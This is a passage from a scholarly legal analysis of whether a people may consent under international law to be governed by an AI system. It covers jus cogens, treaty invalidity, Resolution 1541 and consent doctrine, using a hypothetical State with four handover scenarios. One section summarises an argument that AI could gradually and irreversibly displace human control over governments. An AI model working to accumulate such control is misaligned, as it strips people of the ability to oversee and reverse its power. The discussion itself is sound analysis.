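# Whether a people can lawfully consent to surrender its self-determination to automated governance

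## The question and the law it turns on

Self-determination is the right of a people to freely determine its political status and pursue its economic, social and cultural development. It entered United Nations law with the 1945 Charter, gave colonies their legal claim to independence in the 1960s, and now applies outside colonies as well. The International Court of Justice described it in 1995 as "one of the essential principles of contemporary international law". Saul (2011), in *The Normative Status of Self-Determination in International Law*, observes that it is also one of the most unsettled.

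Self-determination entitles a people to choose its political status freely, which raises the question of whether it may choose to give up that right. The question is older than computers. Colonies have voted to join an existing State or to associate with one, on terms that the UN General Assembly set out in its Resolution 1541 of 1960. A vote to be governed by an AI system would raise a harder version of the question, because power would pass to something that is neither a people nor a people's government, and the voters might have no way to take it back. No court or treaty body appears to have decided such a case, so any answer has to come from rules that States wrote with other cases in mind.

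### The right in the Charter and the Covenants

Under Article 1 of its Charter, one purpose of the United Nations is to build good relations between nations on the basis of "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". The Charter does not define self-determination. The drafting record helps somewhat, and *The Right to Self-Determination* (Cristescu, 1981), a study for the United Nations, collects the relevant parts. The phrase was not in the first draft of the Charter, and the four governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference added it there. In committee, some delegates accepted the principle only insofar as it meant self-government and not secession.

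At that committee stage, the delegates took "a free and genuine expression of the will of the people" to be essential, with in mind the sham popular will that Germany and Italy had claimed for their own ends. A sub-committee also understood the principle to extend to "a possible amalgamation of nationalities if they so freely choose". The drafters therefore accepted from the start that a people could use its right to merge with others. But a people that merges still governs itself as part of a larger body, which differs from giving up government altogether.

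Two human rights Covenants, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966, made self-determination a treaty obligation for the States that joined them when they came into force in 1976. Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is identical to Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so lawyers call it "common Article 1". Under it, all peoples have the right of self-determination, by virtue of which they "freely determine their political status", and member States must respect the right and promote its realization.

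The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Civil and Political Covenant, went further in *General Comment 12* (1984) and called the right "inalienable". In ordinary legal usage, an inalienable right is one that its holder cannot give away. The word is only weak evidence that a people cannot surrender self-determination, because the comment is barely a page long and neither explains the term nor considers a people that wished to give the right up. The Committee's request to governments is more useful. It asked them to describe the "constitutional and political processes which in practice allow the exercise of this right", and complained that many ignored Article 1 in their reports or merely pointed to their election laws. The request makes little sense if a people uses up its right in a single act, such as a vote for independence. It suggests that a people keeps exercising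 the right through working institutions.

Common Article 1 gives its right to peoples, while Article 25 of the Civil and Political Covenant gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives, and to vote in genuine periodic elections. A government that replaced elections with an AI system would have to justify doing so under Article 25, whatever the correct interpretation of Article 1.

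### Who counts as a people, and the two sides of the right

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), which addressed whether Quebec could leave Canada without first negotiating. The opinion does not bind other States, but international lawyers cite it often.

The judges found the meaning of "people" to be "somewhat uncertain", since States had developed the right through agreements and practice without defining who held it. They held that a people may be only part of a State's population, because otherwise the right would largely duplicate the protection that international law already gives to the territory of States. They declined to decide whether Quebecers were a people. The uncertainty has lasted. Experts who met under UNESCO (1989) called for a further attempt to describe the features of a people, and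 the UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples does not define them either, according to the survey *Indigenous Peoples* (2016). A workable meaning is the group that holds the right, such as the population of a colony or of a State, or an indigenous people. The term is easy to apply to the whole population of an independent State, but harder to apply to smaller peoples within it.

Lawyers distinguish external self-determination, a people's choice of its international status, from internal self-determination, its choice of how and by whom it is governed at home. The judges took their account of external self-determination from a 1970 General Assembly declaration, which lists independence, free association with another State, integration into one, or "any other political status freely determined by a people". Under free association, a people governs itself while another State carries out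 some functions for it, and the people can revise that choice. Integration makes a people part of an existing State on the basis of complete equality.

In the judges' view, a people normally exercises its right internally. A right to secede arises at most in three situations: where the people is a colony, where it lives under oppression such as foreign military occupation, and possibly where a State denies a definable group meaningful access to government. The judges left open whether the third is established law. It is the closest to an AI case, since a people under an AI ruler might well have no meaningful access to government. But the judges were thinking of a group that others shut out, and an AI ruler could shut out everybody equally. Secession would also be of little use to an entire population, because it has nobody to secede from.

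Scholars dispute how much the internal side of self-determination requires. Saul contrasts a leading casebook, which suggests that the right may require governments generally to have a democratic base, with the legal scholar Jure Vidmar, who concluded that it includes no right to democratic government. If a people can exercise self-determination under a monarchy or one-party State that it freely accepts, then the absence of elections does not make rule by an AI system unlawful, and an objector needs some other ground.

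### Treaties, peremptory norms and derogation

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between States that is governed by international law. Referendums, statutes, and contracts between governments and software companies are not treaties.

States can agree to set aside most rules of international law between themselves, which is called derogation. For example, the police of one State may not normally operate in another, but two neighbours can agree to let each other's officers pursue suspects across the border. The International Law Commission, whose members the General Assembly elects to codify the law, gives the standard definition of a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, in *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022). A norm is peremptory if the international community of States as a whole accepts and recognizes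 that it allows no derogation and that only a later norm of the same rank can modify it. Acceptance and recognition by a "very large and representative majority" of States is enough. According to Orakhelashvili's *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, an agreement that derogates from such a norm has no validity. A treaty that conflicts with one is void.

"Derogation" can also mean a State's suspension of its treaty obligations during a public emergency. Article 4 of the Civil and Political Covenant allows this for some obligations and lists articles that a State may never suspend. Article 1, on self-determination, is not on the list. Its absence does not settle whether self-determination is peremptory, because Article 4 covers what one government may do in a crisis, while a peremptory rule is one that States may not contract out of at any time.

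The International Law Commission annexed to its text a list of eight norms that it had previously described as peremptory. The right of self-determination is the last of them, after the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture, among others. The list strongly supports the view that no agreement can set the right aside, but the Commission states that it did not attempt to address the content of individual norms. A lawyer can therefore cite the list to show that the right is peremptory, but not to show what it forbids. Eleven years earlier, Saul found lawyers still troubled over whether any aspect of the right was peremptory. He also suggested that the right's content remained vague because a State that helped define a peremptory right precisely might later find its own treaties void. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture about States' motives.

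Self-determination is also unusual on the list. Six of the other seven entries are prohibitions, and the remaining one is the basic rules of humanitarian law. A people exercises self-determination by choosing, whereas nobody exercises the prohibition of torture. Two States that agree to permit what a prohibition forbids plainly derogate from it, but when a people votes to hand over its own government, it is much less clear whether it is setting its right aside or using it. Most of the disagreement about such a vote starts with that question.

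### Four degrees of automation

The legal question depends on how much power a government gives an AI system. The lowest level is advice, where the system forecasts, drafts or recommends and a minister decides. The next is single administrative decisions, where the system grants a permit or assesses a tax under rules that people wrote, and an official or a court can reverse the result. Albania's AI "minister" for public procurement, announced in 2025, seems to belong about here, despite the title. Rule-making is a larger step, where the system issues binding general rules, such as tax rates or criminal penalties, without a vote of any elected body. The highest level is final political control, where the system makes the final decision on everything, including the budget, the use of force and the extent of its own powers.

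The use of AI in government fully raises the question of self-determination only when an AI system makes the rules or holds final political control. When it gives advice or makes individual decisions, people who answer to the governed still decide what the law will be, and ordinary administrative law covers badly made decisions. In this report, automated governance therefore means rule in which an AI system, rather than people answerable to the governed, makes binding political decisions. A handover is the vote, law or treaty that transfers political control to such a system.

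The boundary is less firm in practice than in law. A minister who has approved every recommendation for ten years and no longer employs anyone able to check them holds a power to decide that exists mostly in law. The power to take back, meaning a people's ability to end a handover and govern itself again, must therefore exist in fact as well as in law.

### An invented country

A hypothetical State, Tarnia, helps to separate the issues. Tarnia is independent, with four million people, an elected parliament and a written constitution, and it has joined both Covenants and the Vienna Convention. A small indigenous people lives in its northern highlands. Tarnia's politics have been deadlocked for years, and a movement to let an AI system govern has wide support. Four things might happen.

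In Variant A, 60 per cent of voters in a referendum approve rule by an AI system, under a law that parliament can repeal by an ordinary majority. The system makes the rules and has final political control until parliament acts.

In Variant B, the same referendum also adds a clause to the constitution that forbids repeal, so the people voting that day try to bind all later voters.

In Variant C, Tarnia makes the handover by treaty with a foreign State, whose company runs the system. This is the only variant with a treaty that a peremptory norm could invalidate. It is also the only one in which another State plainly gains a hold over Tarnia's government, which makes the external side of the right to self-determination relevant.

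In Variant D, nobody votes. Ministries adopt the system one task at a time, officials come to depend on it, and after some years no one in Tarnia could run the country without it.

The referendum in variants A and B carries weight, but perhaps less than its supporters would claim. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the Canadian people, acting through their elected governments, could adopt any constitutional arrangements they wanted within Canadian territory. It also held that a referendum has no direct legal effect by itself, that the question and the support for it must both be unambiguous, and that a majority cannot invoke democracy to override the rule of law or the rights of individuals and minorities. This is Canadian constitutional law, and Tarnia's judges could depart from it, but it shows that a court can give a popular vote great weight without treating it as decisive.

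Variant D has the closest link to current writing on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep governments responsive both openly, through voting and similar acts, and indirectly, because States need human labour and thought to function. As AI systems replace that labour, the indirect influence weakens. A State that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Competition pushes officials to delegate more, and the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible without anyone having seized power. The paper argues from incentives, not measurements, and makes no claim about international law. It matters for Tarnia because in variant D no vote, law or treaty hands over power, so there is no moment at which anyone could say that the people had consented or refused.

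### Four views

Lawyers could draw four answers from existing law by extending positions they developed for treaties, colonies and constitutions. The first is that no consent can validate a handover, because self-determination is peremptory and even its holder cannot sign it away. The second is that freely choosing a status is self-determination, so a people that votes for an AI ruler has exercised its right and lost nothing the law protects. The third is that a handover is lawful only while it can be undone, which would probably allow variant A and rule out variant B. The fourth is that the peremptory rule does not apply to a handover, because it protects peoples from domination by others, while different and weaker rules cover the form of government they adopt at home.

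## The view that no consent can validate a handover

A lawyer arguing that no consent can validate a handover would do best to start with variant C, in which Tarnia makes a treaty with a foreign State whose company runs the AI system. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. This rule applies even if both parties understood and wanted the treaty, whereas fraud and coercion can invalidate a treaty only because they impair a party's consent.

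Orakhelashvili describes peremptory norms as public policy rules that serve to deny legal validity to deals that approve or recognise a breach. His example is a peace deal purporting to transfer conquered Ukrainian territory to Russia. Peremptory norms would deny such a deal validity even if governments found it useful.

The argument against Tarnia's treaty works only if self-determination is a peremptory norm and a treaty that hands control of Tarnia to an AI system conflicts with it. If both are true, Tarnia's consent cannot make the treaty valid, and the International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions set out the legal consequences. The conclusions do not themselves bind States, but Orakhelashvili regards most of them as restatements of the Commission's earlier work, including the work that led to the Vienna Convention.

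### What becomes of the treaty

Suppose that Tarnia's treaty permanently gives the company's system final political control, and also lowers tariffs on timber and pays for a hospital. Under Conclusion 10 the treaty would be void from the outset. The timber and hospital clauses would also be void, because under Conclusion 11 a treaty that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm is void in whole and no court may preserve the harmless parts. The rule is harsh, but it probably deters States from adding forbidden clauses, because they would risk little by doing so if they could keep the profitable ones.

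A norm that emerges after the treaty has milder effects. If States came to accept a new peremptory norm against rule by AI systems ten years after Tarnia signed, the treaty would end only from that date. Harmless clauses could survive only if they worked without the rest, the handover had not been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and continued performance would not be unjust. Tarnia's timber clause would probably fail the second condition. In any case, a lawyer who relies on self-determination does not need a new norm.

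Declaring the treaty void would not remove the system from Tarnia's ministries, but Conclusion 12 obliges the parties to eliminate, as far as possible, the consequences of acts they performed in reliance on the offending provisions, and to bring their relations into line with the norm. The foreign State would have to make its company give back control of the budget and the army, and Tarnia would have to put people in charge again. The hospital could stay open, because this duty does not cover acts under the harmless provisions. The Commission explains that the parties must make their best efforts to undo the consequences but need not succeed. If no Tarnian official still knew how to run the treasury, both States could meet their obligations while the system went on collecting taxes for years.

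Before finding the treaty invalid, a court must under Conclusion 20 interpret it, as far as possible, consistently with the peremptory norm. The Court of Justice of the European Union did this in 2016, when it read a trade agreement with Morocco as not covering Western Sahara, out of respect for self-determination. If Tarnia's treaty did not state its duration, a court might read it as allowing Tarnia to end it at any time. A court could not do so if the text made the handover permanent, because it must still follow the ordinary rules of interpretation. Article 53 is therefore most likely to invalidate a treaty that expressly makes the handover irreversible.

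Somebody must also claim that the treaty is void, and a party cannot just announce this and stop performing the treaty. Under Conclusion 21, which is a recommendation, the State should notify the other States concerned in writing and normally wait at least three months. If one of them objects, they should look for a settlement. If they have found none after twelve months, and the objecting State offers to go to the International Court of Justice, the first State should keep performing the treaty until the dispute is resolved. This procedure assumes that Tarnia has a government able to make the claim. If the system controls foreign policy along with everything else, Tarnia might never send the notice.

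There are few precedents because States and courts have rarely used Article 53 to invalidate a treaty, and some scholars have questioned whether the article is still relevant. The Commission replies that States do not generally make treaties that conflict with peremptory norms, which is plausible but does not help decide a doubtful case. The nearest precedent is the Timor Gap Treaty of 1989, in which Australia and Indonesia set up a zone of cooperation in the sea between Australia and East Timor, which Indonesia then held. When Portugal sued, Australia accepted in its 1992 pleading that the treaty would be invalid if it conflicted with self-determination. This is good evidence of how States understand the rule, because Australia was defending its own treaty. But the International Court of Justice dismissed the case without deciding whether the treaty was valid, and the people of East Timor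 had never agreed to it.

### Promises, excuses and other States

Instead of making a treaty, Tarnia might promise other States that it will keep the system for ever. Under Conclusion 15, a State's unilateral act creates no obligation that would conflict with a peremptory norm. The conclusion covers only acts by which a State intends to bind itself under international law. A formal declaration to other governments could qualify, but the referendums in variants A and B would normally change only Tarnia's own law. Variant B's ban on repeal would therefore remain in Tarnia's constitution even if the promise to other States created no obligation.

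For variants A and B, the argument must rest on responsibility rather than invalidity. The Commission notes that a unilateral act that creates no international obligation may still breach a peremptory norm, and that the Commission's conclusions on responsibility then apply. A lawyer would have to show that Tarnia breached its duty to respect its own people's right to self-determination by installing the system.

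The Commission's 2001 articles on State responsibility list circumstances that make an otherwise wrongful act lawful, including necessity and the consent of the affected State. Under Conclusion 18, none of them can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. An arbitral tribunal relied on the same rule in 2015, in *von Pezold v. Zimbabwe*, when it refused to let Zimbabwe plead necessity for discrimination. Tarnia's government therefore could not plead that years of deadlock had left it no other way to govern, and in variant C the foreign State could not plead that Tarnia had agreed.

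Conclusion 18 is the closest the conclusions come to claiming that consent is irrelevant, but the consent it rules out as an excuse is one State's consent to another State's conduct. Neither the conclusion nor its commentary mentions consent by a people. An excuse is also needed only once a breach has been shown.

Tarnia could not opt out of the norm either. Under Conclusions 13 and 14, a State cannot escape a peremptory norm by attaching a reservation to a treaty that contains it or by persistently objecting to it. In the Commission's view, approval by the United Nations would not help. Under Conclusion 16, a binding decision of an international organisation creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and the Commission included Security Council decisions. This step has less support. The United Kingdom denied that any State practice allows a State to disobey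 the Council on this ground, and Russia objected that the discussion was "not based on any practice".

Even if both parties to Tarnia's treaty were content, any other State could complain. States owe the duty to respect self-determination to the international community as a whole, and under Conclusion 17 any of them may hold another responsible for breaching a peremptory norm. The Gambia sued Myanmar on a similar basis under the Genocide Convention, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that it could, even though the alleged genocide had not specially affected The Gambia. One of Tarnia's neighbours could likewise demand an end to the breach, but it could claim reparation only for the benefit of those whom the obligation protects, presumably Tarnia's people. It would also need a court with jurisdiction, and a court does not gain jurisdiction merely because the norm is peremptory.

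Conclusion 19 gives other States further duties when the breach is serious, meaning a gross or systematic failure to fulfil the obligation. They must cooperate by lawful means to end it, and they may not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. The International Court of Justice has applied duties of this kind to breaches of self-determination in its advisory opinions on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory and on the Chagos Archipelago. If a permanent transfer of all political control is a breach at all, it is almost certainly a gross one. Other States would then have to refuse to treat the system's rule over Tarnia as lawful, and a State that supplied the computing power to keep it running might be giving forbidden aid. Ordinary Tarnians would keep some protection, because the Court held in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia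 that States should continue to recognise acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages.

### Support for the first premise

Scholars dispute whether self-determination is a peremptory norm, but support for that status goes back to the drafting of Article 53. The Commission's 1966 commentary on the draft article referred to self-determination, as well as to the slave trade, piracy and the sovereign equality of States. Afghanistan's written comments of 1967 gave "the right of self-determination" as an example of a peremptory norm and added that treaties should generally not be incompatible with such norms. AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African States for legal consultation, reproduced those comments. In a separate opinion in 1971, Vice-President Ammoun of the International Court of Justice also concluded that the right was peremptory, relying on resolutions of the General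 Assembly and the Security Council.

The Court as a whole has been more cautious. Its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which the United Kingdom had detached from Mauritius before independence, treated self-determination as an obligation to all States but did not call it a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*). Robinson (2019), who voted for every finding, went further in *Separate opinion of Judge Robinson* and addressed the right as such a norm.

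His history of the right offers a reason for giving it this rank. Between 1950 and 1957 the General Assembly adopted eight resolutions on self-determination, the last by 65 votes to none with 13 abstentions. One of them called it a "prerequisite to the full enjoyment of all fundamental human rights". Robinson bases self-determination, like all other fundamental human rights, on respect for the dignity and worth of the human person. If all the other rights depend on this one, it is plausible that nobody may bargain it away. In the debates behind those resolutions, however, the right's main opponents were colonial Powers, and the concern was that they would withhold it. A people that holds the right securely and wants to give it up presents a different problem.

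The word "inalienable" is weak evidence for a similar reason. Article 20 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) gives peoples an "unquestionable and inalienable right to self-determination". In a 1966 resolution, the General Assembly had appealed to States to help the peoples under Portuguese domination restore "their inalienable rights". There the word seems to have meant that long colonial rule had not extinguished the rights of the colonised. Neither text was written to address a people that wanted to give up its right.

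### The comparison with slavery

Slavery offers a better model for a rule that disregards consent. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines it as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership. The definition depends on what the owner does, not on how the person came to be owned. A man who signs himself over to pay a debt is a slave if his creditor then treats him as property. In the *Kunarac* case (2002), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not prove that a victim of enslavement did not consent, though consent could still be evidence of whether anyone had exercised an owner's powers.

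An agreement to support slavery is also void. In *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname* (1993), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered an old agreement with the Netherlands in which the Saramaka community undertook to capture escaped slaves and return them to slavery. The Court held that the agreement, if it was a treaty at all, would be null and void because it contradicted peremptory norms. The Saramaka's consent made no difference, but the people who stood to lose their freedom were the fugitives, who had not consented. The decision supports the modest proposition that two parties cannot give away the freedom of a third. That would fit variant C if Tarnia's government signed the treaty without asking the voters, but much less well if the voters had approved it.

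The rule about individual slaves carries over to a whole people in some ways. Like an enslaved person, a people under a permanent AI ruler would have lost the ability to revise its decision, and in variant C a foreign company would have something close to an owner's control over the country's government. Colonialism and slavery are also linked historically. Robinson puts exploitation at the centre of colonialism and observes that in Mauritius it went together with slavery for more than a hundred years. The people's case is even worse in one respect, because a person who sells himself into slavery, the case John Stuart Mill discussed, binds only himself, while Tarnia's voters would also bind children who had no vote.

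The prohibition of slavery differs from self-determination, however, because it forbids a condition regardless of how that condition comes about. Self-determination is a right to choose, so the law judges a political status partly by how it came about. A colony that joins another State after a free vote has exercised its right, whereas a State that annexes the colony by force has violated that right, even if the colony's constitution would be the same in both cases.

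The comparison with slavery also depends on the terms of the handover. Tarnians in variant A can repeal the law by an ordinary majority, so their ruler does not own them. A treaty that excluded any return to self-government would be much closer to slavery. Even then, the comparison shows only that international law can disregard consent to a condition it forbids. Anyone who relies on it must still show that self-determination forbids permanent rule by an AI system.

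### Whether a chosen handover conflicts with the norm

Article 53 cannot establish this. It voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm and defines that term, but it does not specify what any particular norm requires. Delegates noticed this gap at the conference that drew up the Vienna Convention, where Norway complained in 1968 that the draft "stated the effects of those rules but did not define them".

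The Commission's 2022 conclusions do not define "conflict", although the commentary suggests that two rules conflict when States cannot apply both at once without infringing or impairing one of them. The Commission did not define the content of self-determination either, so whether a handover treaty conflicts with it depends on how a court reads the right. A treaty that carries out Tarnia's free choice does not impair the right if it is only a right to choose a political status freely, but if it is also a right to go on governing, a permanent handover impairs it as soon as the treaty takes effect.

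The argument that a handover is void because the norm allows no derogation is therefore circular, since it assumes that a handover is a derogation, which is the point in dispute. On Orakhelashvili's account of public policy, too, the norms invalidate deals that approve a breach, so there must first be a breach. Robinson's opinion supports the premise that the norm allows no derogation but complicates the premise that a handover is one. In his view, self-determination is lawful when it accords with the free and genuine expression of the people's will. He was writing about the passage from colony to independence, so he was not endorsing whatever a people might later choose. But his test makes it harder to condemn a status that a people genuinely chose.

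A more promising way to support the second premise is to ask what the norm is for. Haque (2022) argues in *Peremptory Norms and Fundamental Values* that the content and consequences of peremptory norms are best explained by their function of reflecting and protecting the fundamental values of the international community. He sees the ban on derogation as a result of that function, not as the norms' central feature. A lawyer applying this approach to Tarnia would ask which value self-determination protects. If it protects a people's standing to make its own laws, a permanent handover destroys that value even when every voter approves. But a system that Tarnians built and run themselves might leave the value intact if the aim is to protect peoples from rule by outsiders. People will disagree about which value it is, but that disagreement is at least about the missing premise.

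Without that premise, Article 53 would also void every treaty of union between two States. Such a treaty ends separate self-government for at least one of them, usually for good, and that would be enough to conflict with self-determination. Yet the drafters of the Charter accepted that peoples may merge when they freely choose to.

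## The view that a free choice of status is self-determination

The simplest explanation of why peoples may merge their States is that self-determination protects a people's choice, not any particular outcome. On this view, a people that freely chooses a status is exercising self-determination rather than setting it aside, so the question of whether its consent can override a peremptory norm does not arise.

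A lawyer for Tarnia's voters could argue that the norm of self-determination forbids others to impose a political status on a people. The voters approved rule by an AI system in a referendum, so nobody imposed it on them. The lawyer can therefore accept that the norm is peremptory and that nothing excuses a breach, but still argue that Tarnia has not breached it.

This view is a good answer to anyone who simply assumes that a handover is a derogation. But it relies on its own assumption that the norm does not regulate a status once a people has freely chosen it. The United Nations' rules for colonies are the best test of that assumption.

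### What Resolution 1541 requires

Under Article 73(e) of the Charter, States that administer colonies must send the United Nations information about conditions there. Some governments disputed which territories this covered. Portugal, for example, called its colonies "overseas provinces" and sent nothing. The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (Resolution 1541, 1960) set out when the duty applies. The duty ends once a territory reaches "a full measure of self-government". Under Principle VI, a territory can do this by becoming independent, freely associating with an independent State, or integrating with one.

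Principle VII requires free association to be the people's free and voluntary choice, made through informed and democratic processes, and to respect the territory's individuality and culture. The people remains free to change its status later by democratic means and constitutional processes. It also has the right to determine its internal constitution without outside interference, although the terms of the association may provide for consultations with the other State.

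Principles VIII and IX cover integration. Under Principle VIII, the two peoples must be completely equal, with the same citizenship and the same guarantees of fundamental rights. Both must have equal opportunities for "representation and effective participation at all levels" of the executive, legislature and judiciary. Under Principle IX, the territory should have reached an advanced stage of self-government with free political institutions before integration, so that its people can choose responsibly. The people must know fully how its status will change and must express its wishes by universal adult suffrage, in an impartial process that the United Nations may supervise.

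These principles help Tarnia's voters in one important way. Principle VII guarantees an associated people the freedom to change its mind, but Principles VIII and IX give an integrated people no such guarantee. The Assembly still listed integration as an option, so it evidently accepted that self-determination allows a people to make some choices it has no guaranteed right to reverse.

However, Resolution 1541 requires more than a free vote for either association or integration. An associated people must be able to leave the arrangement, and an integrated people must have an equal part in governing the State it has joined. The Assembly also described the vote in much more detail for integration than for association, perhaps because a mistaken choice to integrate would be harder to correct.

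Principle VI lists association and integration as ways of *reaching* self-government. In the Assembly's view, a colony that integrates with a State on equal terms has gained self-government, so its vote is not a precedent for giving self-government up.

Tarnia is already independent, so the resolution does not apply to it directly. Even for colonies, the Assembly said that the principles should be applied according to the facts of each case. Free association is a fairly good analogy for variant A, because Tarnia's parliament can repeal the handover by an ordinary majority. The analogy is imperfect because free association is a relationship with another State, and an AI system is not a State. A defender of variant B, where the constitution forbids repeal, would have to rely on integration instead.

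### Whether "any other political status" includes rule by an AI system

In 1970, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law* added the fourth status on the list that the Canadian judges used, "any other political status freely determined by a people". It provides that all four are "modes of implementing the right of self-determination by that people".

Read alone, the phrase is very broad. Its only condition is that the people determine the status freely. It does not require equality, representation or a way to reverse the choice. The words can cover an AI system even if nobody in 1970 had one in mind, because drafters add "any other" to a list to include what they have not thought of.

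The rest of the sentence suggests a narrower meaning. Independence, association and integration all describe a territory's relationship to other States. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it, and on that reading "political status" means international status. In variants A and B, the referendum would change Tarnia's form of government but not its international status, because Tarnia would remain an independent State.

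Tarnia's lawyer could also cite the declaration's rule against intervention, which gives every State an "inalienable right" to choose its own political system without interference by other States. Government by an AI system that makes the laws is a political system in the ordinary sense of the words. But this right belongs to the State and protects it from other States. Tarnia could invoke it against a neighbour that threatened sanctions to get the AI system switched off, but not against a Tarnian citizen who complained that the government had taken away her people's right to govern itself.

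Variant C is closer to a change of international status, because a foreign State would gain power over Tarnia's government through its company. The phrase "any other political status" might apply, but so do the declaration's other provisions on self-determination. Peoples must determine their status "without external interference", and subjecting a people to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" violates the principle. A treaty that Tarnia's voters freely approved is not interference just because the other party is foreign. Their approval would count for much less if the foreign State had paid for the referendum campaign, or could alter the system's instructions afterwards without asking Tarnia.

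The declaration also gives some support to the idea that a people's right can end once it has been used. A colony has a status separate from that of the administering State until its people "have exercised their right of self-determination", which implies a completed act. That act ends the colony's separate status, but the declaration does not provide that it also ends the right. Later in the same section, the declaration describes a State that complies with self-determination as having a government that represents the whole people without distinction as to race, creed or colour. The Assembly was therefore still concerned with how a people is governed after independence.

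A court could reasonably find that rule by an AI system falls within the words "any other political status". That reading would be bold, because the Assembly also declared that each principle "should be construed in the context of the other principles". A court that followed this instruction would not read the phrase as permitting a people to adopt a status in which it could never determine anything again.

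### Consent as part of a rule and consent as an excuse

The argument for Tarnia's voters depends on the distinction between preventing a breach and excusing one. Someone who rides off on a borrowed bicycle has not stolen it, because lack of permission is part of the definition of theft. A driver who speeds to get an injured passenger to hospital, however, has broken the speed limit and needs an excuse. No excuse is available for breaching a peremptory norm, so consent can help Tarnia only if it prevents a breach.

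Invited foreign troops are the standard example in international law. Many lawyers regard the prohibition of force in Article 2(4) of the Charter as peremptory, yet governments regularly invite foreign forces to help them. If the prohibition covered all force by one State on another's territory, an invitation could not excuse the breach, because consent cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. The usual solution is to read the rule as forbidding only force used without the territorial State's consent, so that invited troops do not breach it.

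The International Law Commission took a similar position in 2001. In its commentary on Article 26 of the articles on State responsibility, it repeated that one State cannot release another from a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of genocide or torture. It added that "in applying some peremptory norms the consent of a particular State may be relevant". For instance, a State can validly agree to host foreign troops, provided that their purpose is lawful. The Commission also explained that Article 26 does not address whether a breach has occurred.

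This is the best support in the Commission's work for the view that a chosen status breaches nothing. The preceding paragraph of the commentary lists self-determination among the peremptory norms that are "clearly accepted and recognized". But the Commission did not specify which norms allow for consent, and its one example concerns troops. It also referred to the consent of a State, whereas the right of self-determination belongs to a people. In variant C, a treaty that Tarnia's government signed without asking the voters would have the State's consent but not the people's.

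Johnston (2018), in *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm*, finds that scholars use "derogation" in two ways. Some mean only an attempt by particular States to contract out of a norm between themselves. Most mean any rule that makes lawful what the norm forbids. Johnston prefers the broader meaning and concludes that a peremptory norm can have no exceptions, so anything that looks like one, such as self-defence, must be a limit on what the norm covers. On her account, the dispute over Tarnia would depend entirely on how self-determination is defined. If the norm covers a freely chosen handover, no vote can make the handover lawful, and if it does not, there is nothing to excuse.

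Paddeu (2020), in *Military assistance on request and general reasons against force*, rejects the usual explanation of why invited troops are lawful, which is that the prohibition on force covers only force used without consent. On that view, she argues, force used with consent would be harmless and need no justification. But force always harms or threatens international peace, and governments offer and expect justifications for it even when the territorial State has agreed. She concludes that the prohibition covers force used with consent too, and that consent is a defence.

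Paddeu's view that consent is a defence appears to conflict with Article 26, so anyone who adopts it must explain how a defence can succeed against a peremptory norm. Her observation about what governments do is still a useful test for other rules. When a colony votes for independence, nobody expects it to justify the result. If Tarnia's government announced that an AI system would now control the budget and the army, its citizens and neighbours would surely expect reasons, and "the voters agreed" might not satisfy them. Paddeu writes only about force, but her reasoning suggests that a handover could be harmful enough to call for justification even when a majority wants it.

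Consent is nevertheless easier to treat as part of self-determination than as part of the prohibition of force, because of how the two rules are worded. Article 2(4) does not mention consent, so lawyers have to infer it. Common Article 1 provides that peoples "freely determine" their political status, which makes free choice part of the right's definition. Tarnia's lawyer therefore has a better case on this point than a government that has invited foreign troops.

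Even where consent is part of a rule, it has limits. James Crawford, the Commission's rapporteur on State responsibility, distinguished consent that applies a rule from consent that displaces it in a 1999 report, which Butchard quotes in *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent*. A State may apply the rule against force by consenting to a particular use of force on its territory, but it may not consent to eliminate the rule from its relations with another State. For example, a government can invite a neighbour's army to help put down a revolt, but cannot agree that the neighbour may invade whenever it likes.

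Butchard objects that Crawford did not explain where the line falls. He proposes that a State can waive only the parts of Article 2(4) that protect its sovereign rights, namely its territorial integrity and political independence. In his view, it cannot waive the article's ban on force that is inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. The Institut de Droit International (2017), an association of international lawyers, defines a request for military assistance as one that reflects the requesting State's free will and its consent to the terms and modalities of the assistance. A government that agrees to whatever its ally later decides has hardly made a request under this definition.

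The same distinction can be applied to Tarnia's variants. Adopting an AI system under a law that parliament can repeal looks like an exercise of the right to self-determination, because voters can still choose differently later. Forbidding repeal as well looks much more like consent that displaces the right, because it tries to prevent anyone from choosing again. The comparison is not exact, because a people that integrates into another State may also have no agreed way to reverse its decision, and Resolution 1541 permits that.

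### States that ended their own independence

If a State may end its own independence, it is harder to argue that a people may never give up control of its government. The clearest statement that a State may do so comes from a dispute about Austria. The 1919 peace treaty of Saint-Germain made Austria's independence "inalienable otherwise than with the consent of the Council of the League of Nations". Austria repeated the promise in a 1922 Geneva protocol, when other States gave it financial help. In March 1931 Austria and Germany agreed to form a customs union, and the League's Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, whether Austria's commitments allowed it.

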